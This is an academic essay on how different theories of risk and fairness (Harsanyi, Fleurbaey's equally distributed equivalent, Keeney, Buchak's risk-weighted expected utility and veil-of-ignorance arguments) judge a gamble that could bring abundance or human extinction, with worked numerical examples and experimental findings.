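Fair chances become an issue when people have different amounts to gain or lose. Suppose success would add 20 years to everyone's life. Without it, an old person has 5 years left and a young person has 60. For simplicity, let utility be proportional to years of life.

| | Years left if society declines | Years left if the gamble succeeds | Break-even risk | Expected years at p = 40% | Change |
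|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old person | 5 | 25 | 80% | 15 | +10 |
| Young person | 60 | 80 | 25% | 48 | −12 |

Both face the same risk for the same 20 extra years, but the young person stands to lose twelve times as many years. At a risk of 40%, ex ante Pareto gives no answer. If there are as many old people as young, the total expected years of life fall by 2 for each pair, so the gamble should be declined under Harsanyi's rule. It becomes acceptable under that rule if there are more than six old people for every five young ones.

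An ex ante egalitarian who looks only at remaining years instead favours the gamble. Adding the square roots of each person's expected remaining years gives about 10.8 for the gamble and 10.0 for the status quo, because the old person is much worse off and has the most to gain. Bostrom likewise holds that priority to the worse off favours launching sooner. Counting whole lives can reverse the result. Suppose the old person is 80 and the young person 20. They can expect to live to 85 and 80 respectively if society declines the gamble, and to 95 and 68 if it accepts. The gamble now takes years from the person with the shorter life, and the status quo scores slightly higher, at 18.2 to 18.0.

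Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the younger one has a stronger claim just because he has lived for less time, and more plausible that their claims are equal. They are equal if we count total years of life rather than years lived so far. Bostrom also expects medical progress in rich countries to give today's young longer lives in total than people who are now about 80. That would make the old person worse off than the young one, but it doesn't justify the gamble in this example. If the young person has 70 years left instead of 60, the gamble raises the old person's expected age at death from 85 to 95 and lowers the young person's from 90 to 74, which widens the gap and reduces the total.

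The choice between remaining years and whole lives is close to a question Epstein and Segal left open: when to start keeping track of people's chances. Whole lives seem the better measure of whether chances are fair. The old person has already had the chance to live from 20 to 80, and the gamble would risk the young person's chance to do the same. Remaining years may still matter for other reasons, such as compassion for someone who will soon die.

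Society could toss a coin to decide whether to take the gamble, giving each group an equal chance of getting its way. The overall risk of death would then be 20%, the old person would gain 5 expected years and the young person would lose 6. But Diamond's coin allocates a prize that neither claimant yet has, whereas the young person can already expect to live another 60 years. Epstein and Segal discuss a closer parallel, in which surgeons can swap organs between people without cost or danger. When someone's organ fails, the state could force a randomly chosen healthy person to swap with them. A utilitarian would be indifferent to whether the swap takes place, but Epstein and Segal reply that once someone is ill, people no longer have equal rights to the healthy organs, and a further lottery only makes things worse. The parallel is imperfect, since the young also gain if the AI gamble succeeds,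 but it explains why a coin toss would not answer their complaint.

Fairness may not be decisive. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that when we can save either five people or one, tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but we should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness. If there were ten old people for every young one, the old people would together gain 100 expected years for every 12 that the young person lost. Someone who shared Broome's view might then accept the gamble despite its unfairness.

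Changing the gamble would be better than tossing a coin to decide whether to take it. If the risk is below 25%, the gamble improves both groups' prospects, and the old do better than they would at 40%. If the risk can't be lowered from 40%, giving the young more than 40 extra years instead of 20 would also remove the conflict. But making the technology safer takes time, and someone with five years left may not live to benefit from it.

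## Judging by final outcomes: inequality and shared fate

Someone who judges only prospects can end up approving a climate change that is certain to make the world worse. Ex post egalitarians avoid this by working in the opposite order. They first decide how good each possible outcome would be, counting inequality against it, and only then weigh the outcomes by their probabilities. The simplest version applies a function φ to each person's final utility, adds up the results and takes the expected value:

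W = expected value of [φ(u₁) + φ(u₂) + … + φ(uₙ)].

The function is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly, as the square root does, which makes the criterion prioritarian.

This additive criterion can reject an extinction gamble that everyone wants to take. If a is 4, each person would accept a risk of up to 75%. With a square root for φ, the status quo scores 1 per person and the gamble scores (1 − p) × √4, or 2(1 − p), which is below 1 if p is above 50%. At a risk of 60%, the gamble would raise everyone's expected utility from 1 to 1.6, yet the criterion rejects it. Inequality can't be the reason, because everyone fares equally well in every outcome. Fleurbaey considers this an unjustified kind of paternalism. The utilities already reflect how cautious people are, so the square root makes society more cautious than any of its members.

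A prioritarian could reply that she gives more weight to people who are badly off in absolute terms, whether or not others are better off, and that nobody is worse off than the dead. But the same reasoning would apply to someone living alone on an island who is considering an operation with a 60% risk of death and an a of 4. The prioritarian would have to say that the operation is in this person's interest but that it would still be better not to have it, which is hard to believe when the choice affects nobody else.

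### Fleurbaey's theorem

Fleurbaey looks for a criterion that can count inequality against an outcome without overruling people who all share the same risk. He starts from three requirements:

1. Dominance. This is statewise dominance, or a weaker version with "at least as good" in place of "better".
2. Pareto for equal risk. Suppose that under both options everyone would be equally well off in every state. If everyone's expected utility is higher under one of them, that option is better.
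3. Pareto for no risk. If nothing is uncertain and everyone is better off under one option, that option is better.

He proves that anyone who accepts all three should choose the option with the highest expected equally distributed equivalent. This is the level of well-being which, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. If we use square roots to measure inequality, we find it by averaging the square roots of people's utilities and squaring the result:

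e = ((√u₁ + √u₂ + … + √uₙ)/n)².

If Ann has a utility of 4 and Bob has 0, for example, e is ((2 + 0)/2)² = 1. Their average utility is 2, so the inequality between them makes e half the average.

The proof replaces unequal outcomes with equal ones. For any outcome, we can imagine everyone at the same level of well-being, starting very low and rising. Pareto for no risk implies that this equal distribution gets better as the level rises, so at some level, e, it goes from worse than the actual outcome to better. We can then replace the outcome in each state with its equal equivalent. Dominance implies that the option as a whole is as good as before, apart from small margins that Fleurbaey adds to avoid assuming that society's ranking is continuous. Within each state, everyone now has the same well-being, so Pareto for equal risk applies, and the option with the higher expected level of well-being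 is better.

Harsanyi had to assume that society ranks prospects by expected utility. Fleurbaey assumes only dominance. Expected value enters his theorem because individuals already use it for their own risks. The theorem leaves open how much inequality matters, so a utilitarian can accept all three requirements and use the average as e.

In the fully shared gamble, e is a if the gamble succeeds and 0 if it fails, whichever function we use to measure inequality. When a is 4, the break-even risk is therefore 75%, the same as for each individual.

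Under this approach, society may have to overrule unanimous preferences when a risk would produce winners and losers. Suppose that Ann and Bob can each have 2 for certain, or toss a coin to decide which of them gets 5 and which gets nothing. Both expect 2.5 from the toss and prefer it, but its equally distributed equivalent is only 1.25, so society should refuse. Fleurbaey defends this on the grounds that the evaluator already knows the result will be unequal. She doesn't know who will win, but that is irrelevant to an impartial judge. The loser would also have refused the toss if they had known the result. In the extinction gamble, by contrast, the evaluator knows no more than anyone else about whether the outcome will be good, so she has no such grounds for overruling people's preferences.

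So far everyone has had the same a. *Fair management of social risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2016) extends the approach to people with different attitudes to risk and to measures of well-being that do not come from lotteries. If society also follows expected utility, its attitude to equally shared gambles is a weighted combination of its members' attitudes, so the break-even risk for such a gamble lies between the most cautious person's and the boldest person's.

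### Whether the dead count

The 75% also depends on leaving past generations out. Suppose half of the relevant population is already dead and had lives as good as the status quo, so their utility stays at 1 whatever we do. With a = 4 and square roots, success now has an equally distributed equivalent of 2.25 and failure one of 0.25, so the break-even risk falls to 62.5%. As the share of dead people rises, the break-even risk approaches 50%, the figure from the additive criterion. It falls even though nobody alive has become more cautious, because success would now create inequality with our ancestors, which reduces its value, and failure would leave us worse off than they were.

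It seems odd that how well the Romans lived should affect which risks we may take. We could rule this out by adding the principle that if one group shares a risk equally and everyone else faces no risk, the group's unanimous preference should decide. But Fleurbaey proves that this principle and dominance together require a weighted sum of utilities, which leaves no room for aversion to inequality. He considers this a serious challenge to his own approach. The dead don't affect how the additive criterion ranks options, since their utilities add the same amount to each one, but the criterion violates the principle in a different way, by overruling the group's preference.

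One response is to consider only present and future people. The evaluation then depends on when we make it. Fleurbaey considers this a failure of rationality, but one unlikely to cause much trouble in practice. He also suggests that comparisons with the past may be reasonable, because many people think we should not let later generations become worse off than earlier ones. Fleurbaey and Zuber similarly find that, under their criterion, society may pay more than a utilitarian would to prevent a catastrophe that would leave people worse off than the current generation, and less to prevent one that would still leave them better off.

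### Dying together and dying separately

Harsanyi's sum is the same whether everyone shares one risk or each person faces a separate risk of the same size. We can test whether outcome-based criteria distinguish these cases by comparing three threats to a large population. Survivors keep the status quo, worth 1, and the dead have 0.

| Threat | Average utility | Additive criterion, square root (per person) | Equally distributed equivalent, square root |
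|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that everyone dies | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Each person has a separate 10% chance of dying | 0.9 | 0.9 | about 0.81 |
| Exactly 10% of people die | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

Only the equally distributed equivalent distinguishes between the three threats, and it favours the threat of extinction. If everyone dies, there is no inequality, whereas the other two threats would leave some people dead and others alive. By this measure, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 19% to avoid the certain death of 10% of its members.

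The preference for a shared fate becomes more extreme as aversion to inequality increases. Fleurbaey's requirements also allow ex post leximin, which compares the expected well-being of whoever turns out worst off and considers the next worst off only to break ties. Suppose survival has a value of 1 and death a value of 0. If one person is certain to die, the worst-off position has a value of 0. If there is a 99% chance that everyone dies and a 1% chance that everyone survives, it has an expected value of 0.01. Under leximin, a 99% chance of extinction is therefore better than the certain death of one person, which few people could accept.

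Many people have the opposite intuition, that losing everyone is worse than the number of deaths alone would make it. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, discuss an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One environmental problem has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, another has an even chance of killing 400, and a third will certainly kill 200. The expected number of deaths is 200 in each case, but Sunstein would give priority to the first problem. He thinks that losing two-thirds of the US population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

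The economist Thomas Schelling gave an example that favours a shared fate. A family of four must choose among four planes, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. Each person's risk is the same however they split up, but if they fly together, there is almost no chance that some will survive to mourn the others. Rheinberger and Treich contrast this with the US president and vice president, who travel separately. The family wants to avoid bereavement, while the government needs someone to survive and carry on. Extinction would leave nobody bereaved, but also nobody to carry on, so the two examples support opposite conclusions about it.

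Fleurbaey thinks that the wish to avoid catastrophes appeals to us only because we worry that a catastrophe for one generation will prevent later ones from existing. In his framework, the population already covers everyone who matters, including future people, so he considers any extra aversion to catastrophe an illusion. We can check this with his formula. Suppose there would be as many future people as present ones, each with a utility of 1 if humanity survives and 0 if it doesn't. A 10% risk of extinction still scores 0.9. The certain death of 10% of the present population now affects only 5% of the total and scores 0.95², or slightly more than 0.9. With nine future people for each present one, those certain deaths score 0.98. Extinction is then clearly the worse threat, which matches the common intuition.

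This supports his diagnosis, but it also means that the intuition is well founded in the case of extinction, where the worry about later generations is correct. His result favours shared extinction only if we leave out future people. Including them requires assigning a value to never being born, and that value is disputed.

### Keeney on catastrophes and fair risks

In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that a government that judges risks by a utility function over the number of deaths can't both be averse to catastrophes and favour risk equity. A government is averse to catastrophes if it prefers a predictable number of deaths to an uncertain number with the same average. It favours risk equity if it prefers to even out people's individual chances of dying.

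Suppose that in a group of 100, one person is sure to die and the others are safe. If the risk is instead spread evenly, so that each person has an independent 1% chance of death, the expected number of deaths is still one, but there is now a 26% chance of two or more and a tiny chance that all 100 die. Making the risks fairer has therefore made a larger disaster possible. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, prove that, more generally, moving risk from a more exposed person to a less exposed one, without making the first person safer than the second, makes the number of deaths more spread out, provided that everyone's risks are independent before and after.

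That condition matters because risks may depend on one another. Bernard and colleagues consider two people with independent risks of death of 1/2 and 1/4, so the chance that both die is 1/8. Giving each person a risk of 3/8 leaves the expected number of deaths unchanged. If the two people then either die together or survive together, the chance that both die rises to 3/8. But if the risks are arranged so that at most one person dies, they are both fairer and less catastrophic than the original risks.

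Drawing lots for a fixed number of deaths also gives everyone the same risk, and it rules out extinction. Everyone's chances are equal whether people share one extinction risk or face separate risks of the same size, so Keeney's conflict is no reason to prefer the shared risk. A concern for equality in the final outcome does favour it. Someone with that concern has to accept that some will live and others die in order to avoid extinction.

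### What people choose

Experiments have asked people to act as a planner and make such choices for others. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results on risks to life. Thirteen suggest that people accept more catastrophic risks when the expected number of deaths is similar, three suggest aversion to catastrophes, and three are mixed. In one of the studies, researchers asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Twenty percent agreed, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

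Other results are less stable. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), Hammerton and colleagues asked whether a group of 100 should sacrifice one unidentified member for certain or let each member face an independent 1% risk of death. Rheinberger and Treich report that 100 of the 118 participants chose the sacrifice, but that 42 of 53 chose the independent risks when Keller and Sarin repeated the study. Answers also change with wording. Tversky and Kahneman offered two responses to a disease threatening 600 people, one that would save 200 for certain and a gamble in which either everyone or nobody would die. When they described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% preferred the certain option, but 78% preferred the gamble when they described the same outcomes as deaths.

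These studies don't isolate the wish for a shared fate very well, but Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2023) come closer in *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health*. They asked 146 students and recent graduates to choose lifespans for two groups of equal size. Under one option, a coin toss decided which group lived for 40 years and which for 30. Under the other, it decided whether both groups lived for 40 years or both for 30. Participants chose separate fates 53% of the time, with some consistently preferring separate fates and others shared ones. They agreed much more about fair chances, preferring in 82% of choices to toss a coin for the longer life rather than assign it to one group.

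In *Managing social risks* (Rohde and Rohde, 2015), 55 students each decided how to pay ten others real money, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen decision at the end of each session. In the simplest version, payments were €10 or €5. They could depend on one coin toss for the whole group, on a separate toss for each person, or on a random draw giving exactly half the group €10. Average pay is €7.50 in each case, so a utilitarian would be indifferent between all three. If we treat euros as utility and use square roots, the equally distributed equivalents are €7.50 for the single toss, €7.31 for separate tosses and €7.29 for the draw. Across all versions of the payments, students chose the single toss over the draw 61% of the time, as an egalitarian about outcomes would. But they also chose separate tosses over the single toss 58% of the time, which is inconsistent with that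 view.

None of this is direct evidence about extinction. Most of the studies of risks to life involved fewer than 1,000 people, and the choices were hypothetical. People may also respond less and less to each additional death, which would make one large disaster seem less bad than it is. Still, the results fit Fleurbaey's diagnosis fairly well. Train accidents do not threaten later generations, and most people don't seem to think that deaths are worse because they happen together. Even in a ranking task by Sunstein with up to 200 million deaths, the responses leaned towards accepting catastrophes, contrary to his own view.

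### Killing 97% so that 3% can live longer

An objection to Bostrom's simplest model forces a choice between a shared fate and separate ones. Footnote 21 of his paper says that p can be read more generally as the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. The model would then treat a 97% risk of killing everyone the same as a plan to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Both give an average of 42 years of life, slightly more than the 40 or so that people can otherwise expect. But the plan is monstrous, and if we care even slightly about future generations, the objection continues, the shared gamble is even worse, because the plan at least leaves survivors who can have descendants.

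Choosing the victims by lot would give everyone the same 3% chance of a long life in both cases, so an ex ante egalitarian would also rank the cases equally. If utility is proportional to years of life and a is 35, the criteria compare as follows.

| Criterion | 97% risk that everyone dies | Certain death of 97% | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1 |
| Additive criterion, square root (per person) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1 |
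| Equally distributed equivalent, square root | 1.05 | 0.03 | 1 |

A defender of the model could reply that it shows only when life expectancy rises and leaves out how fairly the years are distributed. The last row of the table supports this reply. Someone who uses the equally distributed equivalent can accept the gamble and reject the plan, because under the plan 97% of people are certain to lose everything for the benefit of the rest, while under the gamble nobody gains from someone else's death. This answers the objection as long as we count only existing people. If we value future generations enough, the gamble is again worse than the plan.

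The reply also works less well for smaller massacres. With square roots, killing people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years still raises the equally distributed equivalent, provided that no more than 83% die. Killing a tenth of humanity would raise it from 1 to 28. To reject even that plan, we would have to use roughly a 34th root instead. But anyone that averse to inequality should also prefer a 97% risk of extinction to the certain death of a tenth of the population, if survivors in either case merely keep their present lives.

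So no single degree of aversion to inequality gives acceptable answers to both questions. This suggests inequality is not the main thing wrong with the plan. A more natural explanation is that the plan kills people for others' benefit without their consent. This objection doesn't depend on how many people die or how well the survivors live, and part of it also applies to the shared gamble, which risks people's lives without their consent.

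## Risk-weighted expected utility: giving more weight to the worst case

If someone refuses to toss a coin for a life twice as good, expected utility theory can explain her refusal only by assigning a lower value to the prize. This mixes her caution about risk with her opinion of abundance. Fleurbaey's criterion doesn't separate the two either, because it follows people's own expected utilities when everyone shares the same fate.

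Lara Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, separates how much a person values each outcome from their attitude to risk. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak (2012) objects that expected utility leaves no room for caring about "global" properties of a gamble, such as how bad its worst outcome is. Expected utility weights each outcome by its own probability, regardless of the other possible outcomes.

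### Counting up from the worst outcome

*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) gives the example of someone who could leave a dull but stable job, with a utility of 4, for a risky start-up.

| How the start-up does | Utility | Probability | Probability of doing at least this well |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fails | 1 | 20% | 100% |
| Moderately well | 4 | 50% | 80% |
| Very well | 6 | 29% | 30% |
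| Amazingly well | 7 | 1% | 1% |

The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the job's. We can reach the same total by starting from the worst outcome. She is sure of at least 1, has an 80% chance of 3 more, a 30% chance of another 2 and a 1% chance of another 1:

1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01.

Buchak keeps these steps but lets people give each probability q a weight r(q), where r is their risk function. With r(q) = q², the weights 0.8, 0.3 and 0.01 become 0.64, 0.09 and 0.0001. The start-up is then worth only 3.10, so she should keep her job. In general, if the utilities from worst to best are u₁ to uₙ, and q₂ is the probability of doing at least as well as u₂, and so on, the value of a gamble is

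u₁ + r(q₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(q₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(qₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The function must give an impossible benefit no weight and a certain benefit full weight, so r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it must never fall as q rises. If r(q) = q, the rule is ordinary expected utility. A function that gets steeper as q rises, such as q², describes a risk-averse person, who discounts improvements more heavily the less likely they are. The square root of q describes a risk-seeking person and raises the value of the start-up to 4.88.

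Buchak considers all these attitudes rational. How good and how likely the outcomes are doesn't settle how someone should trade off the good scenarios against the bad ones, and averaging is only one way to do it. But she doesn't consider every attitude reasonable. Someone who never drives for fear of an accident may be perfectly consistent and still give the worst case too much weight.

### The Allais preferences

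The best-known case for departing from expected utility comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Briggs (2015), in a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, sets it out with three prizes, here nothing, $1 million and $5 million.

| Lottery | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| 3 | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
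| 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2, because they don't want to risk getting nothing when they could be certain of a fortune. They also prefer lottery 4 to lottery 3. They will probably get nothing from either, so an extra 1% risk of getting nothing seems worth taking for a chance at the larger prize.

No set of utilities for the three prizes fits both preferences. Lotteries 1 and 2 give the same result as each other in the 89% column, and so do lotteries 3 and 4. Under the sure-thing principle, which Diamond also rejected, that column should not affect which lottery in each pair someone prefers. In the other two columns, lottery 1 matches lottery 3 and lottery 2 matches lottery 4, so anyone who prefers 1 to 2 should also prefer 3 to 4.

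Buchak's rule allows both preferences. If the prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and r(q) = q², lottery 1 scores 1 and lottery 2 scores 0.9901, while lottery 3 scores 0.0121 and lottery 4 scores 0.02. Lowering the chance of a prize from 100% to 99% reduces its weight by 0.0199, while lowering it from 11% to 10% reduces the weight by only 0.0021.

Defenders of expected utility can reply that the table describes the outcomes too coarsely. Ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than getting nothing from a lottery one expected to lose. The contradiction disappears if we give these two outcomes different utilities, though with the utilities above, the worse one would have to be below −9. Broome did the same thing when he counted unfairness as part of the outcome. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew goes further and argues that expected utility can capture every preference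 Buchak's rule allows, if we redescribe the outcomes suitably. Buchak rejects this argument in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. The earlier objection to Broome also applies here, since expected utility rules out very little if we may put anything into the outcomes.

Regret can't make failure worse in the extinction gamble, since nobody would survive to feel it. Someone who redescribes the outcomes would instead have to say that dying in a gamble we chose is worse than dying some other way. But if the redescription matches all of a person's choices, it also gives the same break-even risk, so we can calculate that risk with Buchak's rule whichever side is right.

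### The break-even risk for a cautious person

The worst outcome of the extinction gamble has a utility of 0, and the chance of doing better is 1 − p. The gamble is therefore worth r(1 − p) × a. With r(q) = q², a person should accept if (1 − p)²a is greater than 1, so the break-even risk is

p* = 1 − 1/√a.

For an a of 2, this is 29% instead of 50%, and for an a of 10 it is 68% instead of 90%. We got the same figures earlier by taking the square root of years of life, because (1 − p)²a is greater than 1 exactly when (1 − p)√a is. The two kinds of caution give different results when there are more than two possible outcomes.

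As before, giving more weight to the worst case doesn't reduce the break-even risk if *a* is inferred from the risks a person says she would accept. If she would accept a risk of death of at most 50% for a cure, the cure's inferred value is 2 under expected utility and 4 under q², but the break-even risk is 50% either way.

We can represent stronger caution by raising q to a higher power k. The break-even risk is then 1 − a^(−1/k).

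| Risk function | Break-even risk if a = 2 | Break-even risk if a = 10 | Value of a needed to accept a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| q (expected utility) | 50% | 90% | 1.01 |
| q² | 29% | 68% | 1.02 |
| q⁵ | 13% | 37% | 1.05 |
| q¹⁰ | 7% | 21% | 1.11 |
| q⁶⁹ | 1% | 3% | 2.00 |

When p is small, (1 − p)^k is close to 1 − kp, so the risk gets about k times its usual weight. Someone with a k of 5 treats a 1% chance of extinction much as an expected utility maximiser would treat a 5% chance, and would still accept it for a life about 5% better. She would need a k of about 69 to refuse a 1% risk when abundance would double the value of life. She would then value a 90% chance of any prize at less than a thousandth of the prize itself, much like the woman who never drives. Moderate risk aversion therefore justifies demanding a lower risk or a larger benefit, but it does not rule out accepting a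 small chance of extinction.

The rule also applies if extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive. When a is 2 and extinction is valued at −8, the break-even risk was 10% under expected utility. With r(q) = q², it is about 5%, again roughly half.

### What would forbid a tiny risk

To refuse small risks without being so timid about everything else, a person would need a risk function that falls steeply just below certainty. One example is r(q) = 1 − √(1 − q), which gives a 1% risk of disaster a weight of 10% and a one-in-a-million risk a weight of one in a thousand. With any continuous r, though, she would still accept some risk if abundance is better than the status quo. As p shrinks, r(1 − p) approaches 1, so r(1 − p) × a exceeds 1 for some positive p.

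To refuse every risk of extinction, however small, a person needs a risk function r that jumps at certainty. Suppose r(q) is q/2 for any probability q below 1, and r(1) is 1. Someone with this function would refuse any risk of extinction for a life twice as good. But she would accept a risk of up to 80% for a life ten times as good, so she values certainty rather than safety. Only maximin, which gives no weight to anything short of certainty, refuses every risk for every prize.

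Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, notes that Buchak requires r to be continuous and strictly increasing, so that every possible improvement has some weight. Maximin violates this requirement. Easwaran instead lets r rise without limit as q approaches 1, which gives the worst outcome infinite weight without ignoring the others. Someone with such a function would never trade a status quo with no extinction risk for a gamble with even a tiny risk of extinction.

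The actual status quo also carries some risk of extinction, which greatly changes the answer. Suppose r(q) = −log(1 − q), one of Easwaran's examples, and there is a one-in-a-million chance of extinction even if society declines the gamble. Both options then lead to extinction in the worst millionth of cases, so those cases cancel out. The gamble is worth −a × log p and the status quo is worth −log(0.000001), so the break-even risk is 0.1% if a is 2 and about 25% if a is 10. Even infinite weight on the worst case therefore provides little protection if some chance of the worst case is unavoidable.

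### When ordinary life is uncertain too

Treating the status quo as a certain 1 is also a simplification. A risk-averse person should mark down an uncertain status quo as well. Suppose her life without the gamble has an even chance of being worth 0.5 or 1.5. Its expected utility is still 1, but with r(q) = q² its risk-weighted expected utility is only 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75. If abundance is worth exactly 2, her break-even risk rises from 29% to 39%. If abundance is proportionally as uncertain, with an even chance of being worth 1 or 3, the break-even risk returns to 29%.

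Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, argue that this is a general problem for Buchak. The Allais lotteries make her rule attractive because they leave out the rest of a person's life, but the rule applies to gambles over whole lives. If we add the rest of life to the lotteries in one natural way, Buchak's own model is risk-seeking rather than risk-averse. Briggs objects that people who follow the rule lose a valuable simplification that expected utility often allows, which is to assess one risk separately and add the result to the rest. Under Buchak's rule, the value of a gamble depends on which other risks we face, so a calculation that covers only abundance and extinction may be misleading even if both numbers are right. Buchak thinks these objections don't show that her rule is irrational, though they do show some of its drawbacks.

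### The argument from behind the veil

Buchak uses this rule for individual choice to argue about how society should weigh the interests of the better and worse off. Her argument has five premises.

1. People behind the veil agree on how good each person's situation would be for that person.
2. They give themselves an equal chance of being each person.
3. They maximise risk-weighted expected utility.
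4. They have the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable.
5. Their preferences settle how we ought to distribute benefits.

She takes the first two from Harsanyi's impartial observer without arguing for them and bases the fourth on the principle that we should be cautious on behalf of people whose attitude to risk we don't know. The conclusion is rank-weighted utilitarianism, which uses the same formula with shares of the population instead of probabilities.

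The start-up table can then describe a society in which 20% of people are at 1 and 1% are at 7. Harsanyi's average is slightly higher for this society than for one in which everyone has 4 (4.01 against 4), but the weights from q² reduce the unequal society's score to 3.10 and so favour the equal one. Rawls's maximin also favours the equal society, but it would prefer even a society in which everyone had 1.1 to the unequal one, and Buchak's rule would not. Buchak argues that we owe a justification to everyone who would have done better under another policy, and a stronger one to those who end up badly off.

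If this argument worked for risky choices, it would imply that society should use the most cautious reasonable risk function for the extinction gamble. But Buchak considers only distributions that are certain. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, asks what happens when the distribution is uncertain. Someone behind the veil then doesn't know who she is or which state of the world she is in. Nebel argues that she has no reason to treat these two uncertainties differently, so she should list every combination of person and state and apply r to the whole list.

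The next table uses Nebel's figures for three options whose results depend on a coin toss. With r(q) = q², the better of two equally likely results gets a weight of 1/4 and the worse one 3/4.

| Option | Heads: Ann, Bob | Tails: Ann, Bob | Value of the option to Ann, to Bob | Value of the distribution on heads, on tails | Value behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 32, 32 | 26, 38 | 30 |
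| B | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 38, 26 | 32, 32 | 30 |
| C | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31, 31 | 31 |

Behind the veil, C is the best option. Yet Ann and Bob would both prefer A to C, by 32 to 31, so choosing C violates ex ante Pareto. It also violates statewise dominance, because B produces a better distribution than C whichever way the coin lands, again by 32 to 31. The veil leads to these violations because only the list of numbers matters behind it. C's list is 24 twice and 52 twice, which doesn't show who gets each number or which numbers occur together.

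Society could avoid one of the two violations by applying the weights in stages, but it would then face the egalitarian's dilemma of possibly violating Pareto if it evaluates outcomes first, or dominance if it evaluates prospects first. Nebel sees no reason behind the veil to favour either order. He also quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's remark that the veil achieves impartiality "crudely". He advises supporters of Buchak's theory of rational choice and of rank-weighted utilitarianism not to appeal to the veil, though he does not think the dilemma refutes either theory.

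All three procedures give the basic extinction gamble the same value, (1 − p)²a, because in each state everyone fares as well as everyone else. Nebel's objection therefore does not change the break-even figures, but it does weaken one argument for imposing a cautious risk function on everybody.

The procedures also give the same score to the plan to kill 97% of people, chosen by lot, so that the rest can live 35 times as long. That score is about 0.03, the same as for a 97% risk of killing everyone for the same increase in lifespan. The status quo scores 1, so a person with this risk function can reject both the plan and the gamble. But killing a tenth of humanity on the same terms still scores higher than the status quo, so giving extra weight to the worst case does no better than aversion to inequality at explaining what is wrong with such plans.

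Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, disputes the second premise. Rawls wanted people behind the veil to choose principles for a society's basic institutions. To calculate their chance of ending up in each social class, they would have to know how large each class would be under each principle. Weithman doubts that anyone could know this, because class sizes depend on wages, technology, public services and people's tastes. Buchak has replied that if we did discover such facts, people behind the veil should be allowed to use them, since the facts would not bias anyone in their own favour. Weithman answers that impartiality is not enough, because people who choose principles based on the class sizes in their own society can't use those principles to judge whether the conditions that produced those classes are just.

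This objection has little force against a cautious approach to the extinction gamble. Weithman limits it to Rawls's question and allows that Buchak's framework may suit other questions, such as how to share the uncertain benefits and unequal costs of climate policy. In a fully shared gamble, nobody needs to know the size of any class, because either everyone gets *a* or everyone gets 0. His objection would matter if abundance went mainly to some groups and society were choosing permanent rules for sharing it.

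Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, changes the second premise in another way. Many people would rather bet on a coin they know to be fair than on one that has either two heads or two tails, though they consider heads equally likely for both. If people behind the veil are similarly wary of unknown chances, the argument supports a form of egalitarianism instead of Buchak's view. Stefánsson suggests one could conclude that the veil is too sensitive to modelling choices to settle the debate. This and Nebel's result together seem a good reason not to base a verdict about extinction on the veil.

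### When extinction is not the worst outcome

In all these calculations, risk aversion counts against the gamble because extinction is the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, shows how the result changes if something worse is possible. Longtermists hold that the most urgent priorities are those that make humanity's future long and good. Pettigrew keeps their view of what is good but replaces expected utility with Buchak's rule. His model has four possible futures, and its unit of utility is one year of extremely happy human life.

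| Future | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can pay to lower the probability of human extinction by 1 in 100,000, or to raise the probability of a peaceful, painless extinction by the same amount. The probabilities of the other outcomes adjust in proportion. Under expected utility, lowering the risk is worth about a billion years of happy life. Under risk-weighted expected utility, with a risk function of q^k and k slightly above 1.5, raising the risk is the best option, doing nothing is second and lowering the risk is worst. Someone with a k of 1.5 would value a coin toss between 100 and nothing at about 35, which is not extreme caution.

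The reversal occurs because the rule gives unlikely improvements less weight than their probability and unlikely disasters more. With a k of 1.5, the 1-in-100,000 chance of a long, happy future gets a weight of about 1 in 32 million, while the 1-in-10-million chance of a long, miserable one gets about 1 in 7 million. The happy future is a hundred times as likely but has less than a quarter of the weight, so under this rule, making a long future more probable does more harm than good.

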